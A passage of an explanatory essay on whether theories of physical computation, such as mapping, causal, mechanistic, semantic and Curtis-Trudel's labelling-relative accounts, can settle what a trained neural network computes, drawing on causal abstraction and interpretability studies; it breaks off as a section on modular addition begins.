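# André Curtis-Trudel on whether theories of computation can tell us what a machine learning model computes

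## What it means to say that a physical system computes something

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the program gives the right outputs. Anyone who has the file can read every weight and follow every multiplication and addition between an input and an output, but people still disagree about what a given network computes. One researcher may think it carries out a procedure for addition, while another thinks it uses a patchwork of shortcuts that happens to give the right sums. Rereading the weights will not settle their disagreement. Since the late 1980s, philosophers have argued about the more general question of what makes it true that a physical thing, such as a chip or a brain, computes one function and not another. They call what such things do "physical computation" to distinguish it from computation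 as a mathematical object.

André Curtis-Trudel, a philosopher of science at the University of Cincinnati, works on computational explanation and the use of AI in science. He and a co-author ask whether theories of physical computation can settle what a trained network computes or represents. In *Does the No Miracles Argument Apply to AI?*, Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel ask whether an AI system's good predictions show that it represents the world correctly.

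The question matters to two fields of AI research. Researchers in explainable AI (XAI) look for methods that make the outputs or workings of opaque models understandable to people. Sankaran (2024), in *Data Science Principles for Interpretable and Explainable AI*, separates "glass box" models, which are simple enough for a person to read directly, from explanation methods for models that are not. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find the internal parts and processes by which a trained network produces its outputs. A typical claim in this field, such as "these units add two numbers", is about what a physical system computes.

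### Accounts of implementation

Computer scientists can define a computation without referring to a physical system. A Turing machine is an idealised device that reads and writes symbols on a tape by fixed rules, and mathematicians prove theorems about it as they do about numbers. Implementation is the relation between a physical system and the abstract computation it carries out. Horsman, Stepney and colleagues (2013), in *When does a physical system compute?*, found no consensus on how to tell whether a given system is computing, and Curtis-Trudel (2024), in *Computation in Context*, still sees no clear winner among the proposals.

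The oldest proposal is the simple mapping account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* traces to papers by Hilary Putnam in the 1960s. On this account, a system's microscopic states are grouped into types, and a function f assigns each type to a state of the abstract model. The system implements the model if, whenever it is in a state of type p1 and the model's rule leads from f(p1) to m2, it goes into a state of some type p2 with f(p2) = m2.

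This condition is very easy to meet. A rock warming in the morning sun might pass through the temperatures T, T+1, T+2 and T+3. A two-state device that flips at every step passes through the states 0, 1, 0 and 1. If we map T and T+2 onto 0, and T+1 and T+3 onto 1, the rock counts as computing 0101.

Causal and counterfactual accounts put stricter conditions on the mapping. On a counterfactual account, the right transitions would also have to occur if circumstances had been different. The rock doesn't meet this condition, because a rock at temperature T may well cool down in the evening. David Chalmers requires that each physical state cause the next one, and that separate components of the abstract computation correspond to separate physical components.

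Gualtiero Piccinini's mechanistic account starts from functions in the biological sense, such as the heart's function of pumping blood. A computing system is a mechanism whose parts have the function of transforming states according to a rule that concerns differences between those states, not the material they are made of. This gives Piccinini a natural way to describe errors. On his account, a faulty calculator that returns 5 for 2 + 2 has failed to compute the sum, whereas on a purely causal account it has successfully computed some other function.

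On the semantic account, a system must represent something in order to compute. Shagrir, in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, holds that laptops and nervous systems compute because their states are about something, and that stomachs and hurricanes do not compute because their states are not about anything. Whether a system computes then depends on what makes a state be about something, and philosophers have no agreed theory of that either.

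According to use-based accounts, which Curtis-Trudel classes as "pragmatic", the purposes and conventions of the people around a system help determine which computation it performs. For example, a circuit may be an adder partly because someone uses it to add.

### One gate, two functions

These accounts disagree about what even a very small circuit computes. Dewhurst (2016), in *Individuation Without Representation*, takes the example from Mark Sprevak, and the engineer Ralph Slutz had a similar one in about 1950. The circuit has two input wires and one output wire, each at either 0 or 5 volts. It outputs 5 volts when both inputs are at 5 volts and otherwise outputs 0. The question is whether it computes the logical function AND, which gives 1 only if both inputs are 1, or OR, which gives 1 if at least one input is 1.

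| Input voltages | Output voltage | Truth table if 5 V means 1 (AND) | Truth table if 5 V means 0 (OR) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 V, 0 V | 0 V | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| 0 V, 5 V | 0 V | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| 5 V, 0 V | 0 V | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| 5 V, 5 V | 5 V | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

Both truth tables fit the voltages. Engineers now usually let the higher voltage stand for 1, but in some early electronic computers the lower voltage stood for 1, and nothing in the wiring makes either convention the correct one.

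Sprevak and Shagrir conclude that we need to know what the voltages represent before we can say what the unit computes. Dewhurst disagrees. A unit that outputs 0 volts only when both inputs are at 0 is physically different from the one above, and an engineer with both in one machine could tell them apart without assigning 1s and 0s to anything. Dewhurst takes the pattern of voltages to be the computation, and AND and OR to be uses that people make of it. This removes the ambiguity, but Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021), in *The indeterminacy of computation*, object that an electrical AND gate and a hydraulic one would then compute different functions, as would two electrical gates that run at different voltages. Dewhurst concedes that, taken to its extreme, the view may imply that no two physical systems ever perform the same computation. That seems too much to give up, since we describe a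 machine computationally largely to say what it has in common with machines built differently.

The ambiguity does not affect every circuit. Swapping 0 and 1 throughout the table for AND gives you OR, but doing the same for NOT (which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0) gives you NOT again. Logicians call functions like NOT self-dual. Any circuit made only of self-dual components is itself self-dual, so the choice between the two conventions makes no difference to what it computes.

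We can also get two functions out of one circuit without swapping labels. Fresco, Artiga and Wolf (2024), in *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation*, adapt an example of Shagrir's in which a circuit works with three voltage ranges: low (1–2 V), medium (3–4 V) and high (5–6 V). The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. If low voltage stands for 0 throughout, the circuit computes OR when medium is counted as high and AND when medium is counted as low.

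Piccinini thinks that only this grouping problem is serious, because relabelling changes nothing about how a system works or what it can do. To solve it, Piccinini proposes that computing systems usually perform the task that exploits all the differences they are sensitive to, which here would be the three-valued function. Fresco, Artiga and Wolf doubt that they always do. They connect the circuit to a robotic arm and argue that the voltages and the arm's movements are the same whichever function we ascribe to the circuit, so observing its inputs and outputs doesn't show which function it computes. They would look instead at what the arm's movements are for.

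The grouping problem also arises in neural networks. A unit in a network can typically take a range of values, so anyone who describes it as computing AND has to choose a threshold. Researchers who use causal abstraction, which matches interventions on a simple algorithm to interventions on a network, have to make the same kind of choice.

### Triviality and indeterminacy

Putnam in 1988 and John Searle a few years later argued for a far more radical view, now called unlimited pancomputationalism. It holds that every physical system implements every computational model at once. Searle's example was that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor, because some pattern of movement among its molecules has the same structure as the program.

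Putnam argues that, on the simple mapping account, a rock implements any automaton without inputs or outputs, because we can label the rock's states to match the automaton's. Suppose the automaton passes through the states A, B, A. We can divide the next few minutes into three intervals. Putnam assumes that the rock is never in exactly the same microscopic state twice, so each interval supplies new states to label. If we label the rock's states in the first and third intervals A and those in the second B, the rock goes through A, B, A and so implements the automaton.

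If Putnam's argument works, it undermines computational explanation. Curtis-Trudel gives the example of a laptop that takes time proportional to n² to sort n digits. The obvious explanation is that it runs selection sort rather than mergesort, which is faster. But if the laptop implements every sorting algorithm at once, it implements mergesort too, so we can't explain its speed this way. Curtis-Trudel's own answer to Putnam makes implementation relative to a way of labelling the system.

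Putnam's conclusion is weaker for automata that have inputs and outputs. The recipe then yields only the automata that produce the right output for each input, though there are still infinitely many of those. This weaker conclusion is the one that matters for neural networks, because researchers can record a network's inputs and outputs but disagree about how it gets from one to the other.

The AND/OR unit raises a much milder problem, which philosophers call the indeterminacy of computation. A system that fits one computational description also fits a few others, and nothing seems to pick out one of them. Indeterminacy is easy to confuse with triviality. Hemmo and Shenker give "pancomputationalism" and "indeterminacy" as alternative names for a single theorem, even though the theorem is only that certain computing systems perform more than one computation.

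There are sixteen functions from two binary inputs to one binary output. If we keep the grouping into 0 and 5 volts and use the same labels on every wire, there are two ways to assign the labels, so the unit computes two of the sixteen functions. Searle's wall would compute all sixteen and also implement the WordStar program.

The two problems also differ in that the replies to Putnam answer only his. Jack Copeland objected that Putnam's labels are written after the fact, by someone who already knows which computation the rock is supposed to perform. Chalmers and Copeland both added that the labels don't cover what the rock would have done in other conditions. Neither objection applies to the AND/OR unit. Its input voltages cause its output voltage, it would have responded correctly to any of the four input pairs, and we can fix the labels before switching it on. All of this is true under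 both the AND and OR readings, so a philosopher can refute Putnam completely and still not know which function the unit computes. The unit doesn't support Putnam either, since fitting two computational descriptions is far from fitting every one.

Fresco, Copeland and Wolf draw a practical lesson for neuroscience. Suppose that the recordings from a group of neurons fit a function f. Explaining the animal's behaviour by saying that the neurons compute f would be hasty, because the same recordings may fit another function g just as well. Saying that the neurons compute "f or g" would still predict what they will do, but it is less informative. Fresco, Copeland and Wolf recommend also looking for further facts, for example about neighbouring structures, that would rule out g as the explanation.

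### Williams's three questions

Some of the disagreement between the accounts may come from their answering different questions. The philosopher Danielle Williams (2023), in *Implementation and Interpretation*, separates three:

- Implementation: under what conditions does a physical system implement a computational structure?
- Interpretation: which computational process does the system perform?
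- Individuation: what distinguishes systems that compute from systems that don't?

Williams traces the confusion to Chalmers, who asked in 1995 when a physical system implements "a given computation". Chalmers meant an abstract structure, such as a particular automaton. Later readers took the phrase to mean a particular process, such as adding, and looked for what distinguishes adding from other processes. Williams thinks the mapping and causal accounts answer the implementation question and the semantic accounts answer the interpretation question, so one can accept an account of each kind. She considers Piccinini's mechanistic account the only full theory that answers the individuation question.

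The AND/OR unit fits this scheme well. We can use a causal account to establish that the unit has a certain two-state structure. Whether to call that structure AND or OR is a question of interpretation, which we could answer with a semantic or use-based account. Williams also finds two kinds of triviality in Putnam's argument. The first is that too many things, including rocks, turn out to have a computational structure. The second is that a system can be interpreted as performing any process. Indeterminacy seems to resemble the second kind, but it is milder and bounded.

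Not everyone separates implementation from interpretation. *Implementation as Resemblance* (2020) starts from two questions, what distinguishes computing systems from other systems and what distinguishes systems that compute different things, and answers both with implementation. Shagrir holds that semantic properties are part of the nature of computing systems, so he probably wouldn't agree that he has only been explaining how to interpret them. (Williams lets semantic theorists keep this claim about semantic properties as their answer to the individuation question.) Still, the unit gives some reason to keep implementation and interpretation separate, because someone could know everything about its causal structure and be unable to say whether it computes AND or OR.

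Nobody doubts that the chips running a trained network compute, so the individuation question hardly arises, and the program specifies the arithmetic they implement. Researchers dispute whether that arithmetic, under some grouping of its intermediate values, also amounts to a procedure for adding numbers or parsing a sentence. This dispute may well fall under both of Williams's headings, since it seems to be about interpretation, but a procedure for adding is also an abstract structure that the network either implements or doesn't.

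## Whether a theory of physical computation can settle what a network computes

No text of the paper that Curtis-Trudel and his co-author wrote on this question is publicly available (in mid-2026 neither his PhilPeople profile nor his list on PhilSci Archive included it), so this is a rough reconstruction of its argument from his other work. Any trained network fits many computational descriptions, each true only relative to a choice about which of the network's states count as which computational states. Neither physics nor a general theory of computation determines that choice, which depends on the question we want to answer. So a theory of physical computation can't settle by itself what a network computes, although experiments can once someone has made the choice.

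The papers behind this reconstruction are about physical systems in general, so the application to trained networks is part of the reconstruction too.

### Why explanation seems to need one description

In *The determinacy of computation* (2022), Curtis-Trudel discusses an apparent conflict between the indeterminacy of computation and its use in explanation. To explain what a machine does by what it computes, we seem to need exactly one computational description of it.

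*Computation in Context* gives a reason for wanting a theory to assign each system only one computation. Curtis-Trudel points out that explanations often work by contrast, as when we say a laptop sorts slowly because it runs selection sort rather than mergesort. We can also contrast different systems. The visual system computes depth from the small differences between the images in our two eyes, which partly explains why healthy people grasp objects well and people with certain brain injuries don't. This explanation would fail if the injured brains carried out the same computation.

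On the simple mapping account, these contrasts disappear. Curtis-Trudel shows why with a technique from mathematical logic called Push-Through. Take a computational model with a set of states S_M and a transition function T_M, which gives the next state for each state. Suppose that a physical system has a set of state types S_P of the same size, so that a function f can pair the two sets off one to one. We can then define a transition function for the physical system:

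T_P(s₁) = s₂ exactly when T_M(f(s₁)) = f(s₂)

The two structures match perfectly because we copied one from the other. The construction uses only one fact about the physical system, which is how many states it has. Curtis-Trudel assumes, as Putnam did, that an ordinary object has infinitely many states.

A network has fewer states if we distinguish them only by the numbers it stores. Suppose it has 1,000 hidden units (the units between input and output), each storing a 16-bit number. Together these units have at most 2^16,000 states, and the network's inputs may produce only a small share of them. Push-Through then gives us only the computational models that have no more states than the network reaches, but there are still far too many of these models to support an explanation by contrast.

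Curtis-Trudel also notes that descriptions of this kind always fit in hindsight. Whichever path a robot takes through a maze, it implements some path-finding algorithm that would have sent it there, but nobody could have used this fact to predict the path. Likewise in XAI, if a researcher explains a network's output after seeing it, and could have explained any other output equally well, the explanation carries no information about the network.

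### Counting cards and labelling states

Most philosophers respond to Putnam by adding conditions that rule out the bad mappings. Curtis-Trudel doesn't dispute unlimited pancomputationalism, but he denies that it makes computation trivial. He compares computation to counting, using an example from the nineteenth-century logician Gottlob Frege. If you hand someone a pile of playing cards and ask for the number, they can't answer until they know whether you mean cards or packs. The same pile is both fifty-two cards and one pack, and we could get almost any other number by choosing units such as half-cards or thirds of cards. But nobody concludes that counting is trivial, because once you ask how many cards there are, only one answer is right.

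Curtis-Trudel calls the computational counterpart of "card" or "pack" a labelling scheme, which is a way of regarding a system computationally. If we choose a scheme on which 5 volts stands for 1, the AND/OR unit computes AND, not OR, and we could discover by measuring it that we were wrong about this. He also argues that we can have non-arbitrary grounds for choosing one scheme over another. He can therefore answer the demand for a single description by saying that explanation requires one only relative to the scheme in use, and that other descriptions can be true relative to other schemes.

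Schweizer, who also ties computational descriptions to our purposes, concludes that there is no independent fact about what a system computes. The comparison with counting suggests a weaker conclusion, since we choose whether to count cards or packs but not how many cards there are. Coelho Mollo, in *Against computational perspectivalism*, doubts that any position of this kind is stable. He argues that views which make computation relative to a perspective either turn out to be views that do without perspectives or give an implausible account of physical computation.

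### Three descriptions of a small network

We can try these ideas out on an invented network that takes two digits and outputs 1 if their sum is 10 or more, and 0 otherwise. (Anyone who adds long numbers by hand has to work this out to know whether to carry a one.) The network has one hidden unit, whose value is the sum of the two digits. The output unit gives 1 if that value is at least 10. Here are three descriptions of what the network does:

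- Adding: the hidden unit's values stand for the numbers from 0 to 18. The network adds the digits and then compares the sum with 10.
- Carrying: hidden values below 10 stand for "don't carry" and the others for "carry". The hidden unit has already made the decision, and the output unit passes it on.
- Look-up: the network stores 100 answers, one for each pair of digits, and retrieves the right one.

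All three descriptions give the right output for all 100 pairs. But if we may label only the hidden unit, the look-up description is false. The pair 3 and 5 and the pair 4 and 4 both give that unit the value 8, so the value can't stand for one table entry rather than the other. If we may label the state of the whole network, including its inputs, each pair of digits has its own state and the look-up description fits.

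The simple mapping account allows all three descriptions. A causal account can rule out look-up, because the output unit responds only to the hidden unit. If we set the hidden unit to 8 by hand, the output is 0 whatever the digits were. But a causal account doesn't distinguish adding from carrying, because both descriptions correctly predict that the output flips when we change the hidden value from 8 to 12 and stays the same when we change it from 12 to 17.

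On Piccinini's mechanistic account, we would ask what the hidden unit's function is. For a pocket calculator, an engineer's design would help answer this, but nobody designed the hidden unit. Training kept its weights because they led to fewer wrong outputs, which they would have done under either description. Piccinini's rule of thumb, that a system usually performs the task that exploits all the differences it is sensitive to, doesn't clearly help either. The hidden unit distinguishes nineteen sums, but the output unit is sensitive only to whether the value reaches 10.

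Use-based accounts have difficulty with the hidden unit because people use the output and never see the unit. A semantic account requires us to know first whether the hidden value is about the sum or about the need to carry, which seems no easier than the original question.

Fresco and colleagues would expect this kind of result, since they hold that a system's dynamics usually do not determine which function it computes. Adding and carrying differ in how they group the hidden unit's values. Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir argue that philosophers have used the term "computational indeterminacy" for two distinct phenomena, one of which concerns this kind of grouping.

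Curtis-Trudel would presumably ask what we want the description for. Someone who hopes to reuse the hidden unit in a network that does sums needs the adding description. Someone who only wants to predict the output needs only the carrying description. The look-up description would mislead them both, because it suggests that we could correct the network's answer for 3 and 5 without changing its answer for 4 and 4, which no change to the output unit could do.

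The example also gives some support to Coelho Mollo. Researchers who want to predict or edit a network need descriptions that remain accurate when they change something inside it, which is roughly what causal accounts require. For that purpose, the relative view is nearly the same as a causal one. But a causal condition still leaves choices open. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, ask which of the causally and counterfactually faithful mappings between a physical system and a computational model we should admit.

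### Anderson and Piccinini's objection

Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini think we do need a general criterion for when a physical system computes, and they defend one in their book *The Physical Signature of Computation*. They compare unlimited pancomputationalism to the idea that a block of marble already is every sculpture someone could carve from it. In The Brains Blog's *Who's afraid of unlimited pancomputationalism*, Curtis-Trudel answers with Frege's example of the cards, and Anderson and Piccinini reply.

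In his commentary, Curtis-Trudel suggests that we should treat the causal, counterfactual, mechanistic and semantic accounts as proposals about how to use computational notions for particular scientific ends, rather than as rival theories of what computation is. This premise matters most for the reconstructed argument. If he's right, there is no point in first finding the true account and then using it to determine what a network computes. He admits that he has no better argument for this outlook than that "it lets us avoid questions better left unasked".

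Anderson and Piccinini reply that the comparison with counting fails. First, they deny that concepts settle how many things there are. If someone arranges a thousand cat statues in the shape of a cat, the concept "cat statue" fits both the thousand small statues and the one large one. The number depends instead on a partition, a way of dividing the whole into parts with nothing left over. Each partition has exactly one number of parts, so counting is objective once we have specified the partition.

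They say that nothing similar holds for Putnam's and Searle's descriptions, which are assigned arbitrarily and capture nothing about how the physical system is built or behaves. We can group a system's possible states in many ways, but on their view only some groupings support claims about what the system computes. The groups must satisfy a condition they call physical-computational equivalence, along with further conditions for what they call a robust implementation.

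This is a good objection to treating all labelling schemes alike, but it doesn't narrow the descriptions down to one. Anderson and Piccinini accept that one system can have several legitimate computational descriptions, because a robust implementation of one computation may contain robust implementations of simpler ones. Adding and carrying seem to be related in this way, since we get the carrying description by sorting the nineteen sums into two groups. The two descriptions can both be correct, so asking which of them the network really computes may be a mistake.

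The two sides would disagree about the look-up description. Anderson and Piccinini could say that it's false of the network. Curtis-Trudel, who doesn't rule out unlimited pancomputationalism, could allow that it's true relative to some scheme, but that nobody has a reason to use that scheme. This difference matters to a philosopher who wants to know what computation is, but much less to a researcher deciding how to edit the network, who will disregard the look-up description either way.

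Anderson and Piccinini also separate computational modelling from computational explanation, a distinction that is useful for XAI. A meteorologist can model a storm on a computer without supposing that the storm computes anything. Similarly, XAI researchers often fit a simple model, such as a short decision tree, to a network's inputs and outputs. The tree may correctly predict most of a bank's automated loan decisions even if nothing inside the network resembles it. A researcher can offer the tree as a summary of the network's behaviour without labelling the network's internal states, but a researcher who claims that the network decides by following the tree needs those labels and should say what they are.

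In the same reply, Anderson and Piccinini wonder which scientific context would be better served by not asking what it takes for a physical system to compute. Research on trained networks might be one, because a criterion that separates computers from rocks could still allow both adding and carrying as answers to what a network computes.

### Whether engineers need a theory

Curtis-Trudel's other papers don't all support the same conclusion. Philosophers usually give one account of computation in mathematics and another of computation in physical things. In *Why Do We Need a Theory of Implementation?* (2022), he observes that they have done little to justify this split, and he defends it by arguing that a single account is untenable. He adds that philosophers still need to work out how the two kinds of computation are related. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly notes that the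 mathematical theory of computation doesn't itself cover its relation to concrete machines. All this suggests that we need a theory of implementation, even if its purpose isn't to tell us which algorithm a network uses.

His 2023 review of Part II of Primiero's book *On the Foundations of Computing* is more sceptical. According to its abstract on PhilPeople, Curtis-Trudel finds Primiero's account of physical computation attractive but obscure at crucial points, and not wholly satisfactory on miscomputation (when a system computes incorrectly). He ends by tentatively suggesting that the engineering foundation of computing doesn't require a theory of physical computation.

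This is plausible for ordinary engineering. Someone who builds an adder can test it against a specification without any view about what makes a physical thing an adder. Perhaps people who study trained networks don't need a theory either. They choose labels, change something inside the network and check whether it behaves as predicted. This supports the reconstructed argument.

The support is limited, however, because a trained network usually comes with a specification only for its outputs. Suppose our small network receives 7 and 5, and a fault gives the hidden unit the value 13 instead of 12. The output is still 1, which is correct. On the adding description the network has made a harmless mistake, but on the carrying description it has made none. An engineer with a design document could say which it was, but a trained network has no such document, so researchers have to decide for themselves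 what would count as an error inside it.

Curtis-Trudel's resemblance account of implementation is the strongest challenge to the argument. On this account, a system implements a computation by resembling a computational architecture, and Curtis-Trudel holds that architectures have causal and spatiotemporal features as well as mathematical ones. A network could then match an algorithm's transitions under some labelling scheme and still not implement it. For example, a look-up table has separate entries that we can change one at a time, and our small network has nothing like that. The account would therefore rule out look-up without appeal to our purposes, but it would probably still allow both adding and carrying.

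### Machine learning models as mathematical objects

Philosophers who ask what it means to explain a network's output usually start from explanations in science, which are often causal. Buijsman (2026) instead argues in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics* that machine learning systems are best thought of as mathematical objects, which have no causes or effects, and that we should interpret explanations of them accordingly.

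Suppose a bank tells a loan applicant that its model would have approved the loan if the applicant's income had been £5,000 higher. If the model is a mathematical function, this is a claim about the function's value at another point, even though it sounds like a claim about cause and effect. Similarly, x² is 9 when x is 3 and 16 when x is 4.

Some facts about networks seem to have mathematical explanations. If a network's units can only add, multiply by fixed weights and replace negative numbers with zero, the network computes a function made up of finitely many straight pieces. Training therefore cannot make it return x² for every number x, and explaining why does not require any facts about the hardware.

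Curtis-Trudel can't dismiss Buijsman by saying that computational explanation is always causal, because he rejects at least two versions of that claim himself. In *Limitative computational explanations* (2023), he argues that mechanistic and intervention-based accounts both overlook explanations of why certain problems can't be solved.

If Buijsman is right, a theory of physical computation may be the wrong tool because it's about things like chips, and a machine learning model isn't one of them. That is a simpler reason than the reconstructed argument gives. Some work in mechanistic interpretability already tends toward this view. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between the goal of a computation, the algorithm that achieves it and the algorithm's physical implementation. It places both the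 matrix multiplications and the hardware at the level of implementation, and takes claims about a network's computations to be about the algorithm and the goal.

One reply is that networks can be mechanisms even if we ignore what they are made of. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) grants that networks may seem too abstract to count as mechanisms, but answers that the same computation can run in many physical media, and that XAI researchers can usually work with a network's functional parts and leave out the physical details. This concedes a lot to Buijsman, because if the physical details hardly ever matter, it's natural to suspect that the explanation is mathematical.

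Physical details sometimes matter. Chips round numbers as they add them, and the result depends on the order of the additions, so the same weights can produce slightly different outputs on different hardware. We have to refer to the chips to explain such a difference, so a deployed system is more than a mathematical object. But this doesn't undermine Buijsman's view of most XAI explanations.

A better reply to Buijsman is that the model is a mathematical object, but the problem of many descriptions remains. We can write our small network as h = a + b, with output 1 if h ≥ 10. The adding and carrying descriptions both fit this formula, and we still have to say what the values of h stand for. The look-up description also fits if we may label a, b and h together. Push-Through needs only two sets of states of the same size, and neither set has to be physical.

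The test that ruled out look-up also works here. Earlier we set the hidden unit to 8 by hand; now we replace h with 8 in the formula and calculate the output. So the conditions that philosophers devised to avoid the conclusion that rocks implement every automaton can be useful even when both sides of the mapping are mathematical. But on Buijsman's view, we can't appeal to the hardware, or to a part's physical function, to choose between two descriptions that fit the mathematics equally well.

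## How the problem appears in experiments on trained networks

We could compare descriptions of the digit-adding network by hand because it has only one hidden unit. Larger networks need a systematic test, and causal abstraction is the strongest candidate. Geiger and colleagues use it to make Chalmers's causal account of implementation more precise. If only one algorithm passed their test for each network, a theory of implementation could determine what a network computes, and the argument reconstructed from Curtis-Trudel's papers would be wrong.

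### Swapping values between runs

Their running example is a task that psychologists give to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and judges whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. A simple algorithm uses two intermediate variables. B₁ is 1 if the first pair matches and 0 if it doesn't, B₂ is defined the same way for the second pair, and the answer is yes if B₁ = B₂.

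Now take a network with four inputs, x₁ to x₄, each 0 or 1. Its first hidden layer has four units:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄) and h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

If x₁ and x₂ match, h₁ and h₂ are both 0; otherwise one of them is 1. Later layers turn the four hidden values into an answer. An alignment map specifies which network states correspond to which values of the algorithm's variables. Here it could set B₁ to 1 when h₁ = h₂ and to 0 otherwise, and set B₂ in the same way from h₃ and h₄.

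To test the map, we intervene on the network. The inputs 1, 1, 0, 1 should give the answer no, because only the first pair matches. The inputs 1, 1, 0, 0 make h₃ and h₄ both 0. We run the network on 1, 1, 0, 1 but overwrite h₃ and h₄ with those zeros. In the algorithm, this corresponds to changing B₂ from 0 to 1, which changes the answer to yes. If the network implements the algorithm, its output must also change to yes.

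Geiger and colleagues state the general condition roughly as follows. For every intervention i that the map covers,

τ(network's state after i) = algorithm's state after ω(i)

where τ translates states and ω translates interventions. In practice, researchers sample many swaps like the one above and report how often the network's output agrees with the algorithm's. They call this share the interchange intervention accuracy.

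In trained networks, an algorithm's variables rarely match sets of neurons so neatly. In earlier work on this task, Geiger and other colleagues could not match B₁ and B₂ to sets of neurons, but they did find the algorithm after a rotation, which replaces the individual neuron values with weighted sums of them. An alignment map can therefore first recombine the neuron values reversibly into new variables, and then group those variables' values. This result is good evidence that a theory of implementation can guide research. Some psychologists had doubted that neural networks could generalise on such tasks. With the theory, researchers could state a definite hypothesis about how one network did so, which the swaps could have refuted.

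The problem arises when we decide which recombinations to allow. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit that calculates the final answer from all four inputs in one step, stores it as D₂ and outputs it. The circuit also stores whether the first pair matches, as D₁, but the output doesn't depend on D₁. We can recombine these variables reversibly by keeping D₁ and replacing D₂ with a variable for whether D₁ and D₂ agree. That new variable always equals B₂. So under this map the circuit implements the algorithm with two intermediate steps, although no component of the circuit stores whether the second pair matches. But the matching interventions become strange. To set B₁ to 0, we have to rewrite the rule the circuit uses to calculate D₂.

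Geiger and colleagues worry about this partly because they think that internal states often get their content from their causal role. If we say that the circuit implements the algorithm, we seem committed to saying that it represents the second pair as matching, and looser maps would commit us to ever more such claims. Looser maps also make it harder to say that a network misrepresents something. Suppose a network follows the algorithm except on one input, where it treats a mismatched pair as a match. We would like to call this an error, but a slightly more complicated algorithm fits the network perfectly, and by that algorithm the network makes no error. To call it an error, we have to prefer the simpler description to the more accurate one.

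### Counting the circuits in a small network

To find out how many descriptions pass the tests in practice, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, chose networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

In a circuit-first search, they tried every way of deleting neurons and connections, and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they looked for ways to read every neuron as a logic gate consistent with the neurons feeding into it. They found an average of 535.8 readings per circuit, or 45,543 in all. In an algorithm-first search, they wrote down two ways of building XOR from simpler gates and looked for sets of neurons that could stand for the intermediate gates. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange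 intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

Méloux and colleagues then trained more networks with different random starting weights and different sizes. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median count rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading. The counts fell when a network had to compute up to four gates at once, so spare capacity probably explains part of the problem. But the problem persisted in a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, whose last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

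I'd be careful with the largest of these numbers. Two circuits count as different even if one just has an extra connection that the other works without, so not all 45,543 readings are serious rivals. The algorithm-first result is harder to dismiss, because two different algorithms scored perfectly on the same causal test.

This is the indeterminacy of the AND/OR unit on a much larger scale. Méloux and colleagues didn't even count readings that only swap 0 and 1, which is the ambiguity the unit is famous for. In some of their networks they found no valid mapping or reading at all, which shows that the tests can fail and that this isn't triviality.

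### Maps that can fit any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved something close to triviality in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. They showed that if an alignment map may recombine neuron values in any reversible way, then any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves the task. The proof also assumes that the set of possible inputs is countable, that the network is big enough for the algorithm's steps to fit in order, that different inputs produce different states in every layer, and that for each possible output, every layer has a state that leads to it.

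The last two assumptions roughly explain why the theorem holds. If every input puts a layer in a different state, a complicated enough map can recover the input from that state. The map can then be built to fit whatever the algorithm would do with that input, and some state always produces the output the algorithm requires.

Sutter and colleagues' theorem matches Putnam's weaker conclusion about automata with inputs and outputs. The usual reply to Putnam is to demand causal and counterfactual structure, but this doesn't work against Sutter and colleagues because their maps also pass intervention tests. Geiger and colleagues accept this and call the theorem an even stronger triviality argument.

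A theorem about what maps exist might not matter if nobody could find the maps, so Sutter and colleagues trained some maps on language models from the Pythia family. The models read sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other, and have to name the recipient. The candidate algorithm picks the recipient based on the order in which the names occur. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters had learned the task. With flexible non-linear maps, though, the algorithm fitted models of every size, and it perfectly fitted even untrained models with random weights. The theorem doesn't cover the untrained models, since they can't do the task.

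A perfect score on an untrained model reflects the map, which has learned the task itself. Two further results suggest ways to detect this. The first is that linear maps, which include rotations, came close to a perfect score only on the fully trained model. Sutter and colleagues say that this inclines them towards linear maps but that they can't justify it formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they may learn some of the task too. The second result is that the non-linear map scored badly on test sentences with names that were not in its training data, so it had apparently memorised names.

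Other interpretability methods have also produced plausible explanations of random networks. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) compare these results to a 2009 study in which standard brain-scan analysis found responses to human emotions in a dead fish. They want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty and to test it against explicit alternatives.

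Geiger and colleagues respond to the theorem by accepting that a network may implement every algorithm for its task, rather than by tightening the definition of implementation. They accept this because each map gives us, in principle, a way to control the network. But they deny that every such claim explains much. We usually want to know what a network will do with new inputs or after more training, and a map that fits only the inputs we used to find it doesn't help with that. This position is closer to Curtis-Trudel's than one might expect from a causal theory, since he also allows many descriptions and relies on our purposes to choose among them. Geiger and colleagues add that we can test the choice by checking whether the description continues to predict correctly.

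### The Clock and the Pizza

Researchers have also disagreed about algorithms that nobody built to make a philosophical point. The best-known case is modular addition, in which a network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number such as 59. We add hours on a clock the same way, with 12 as the fixed number.

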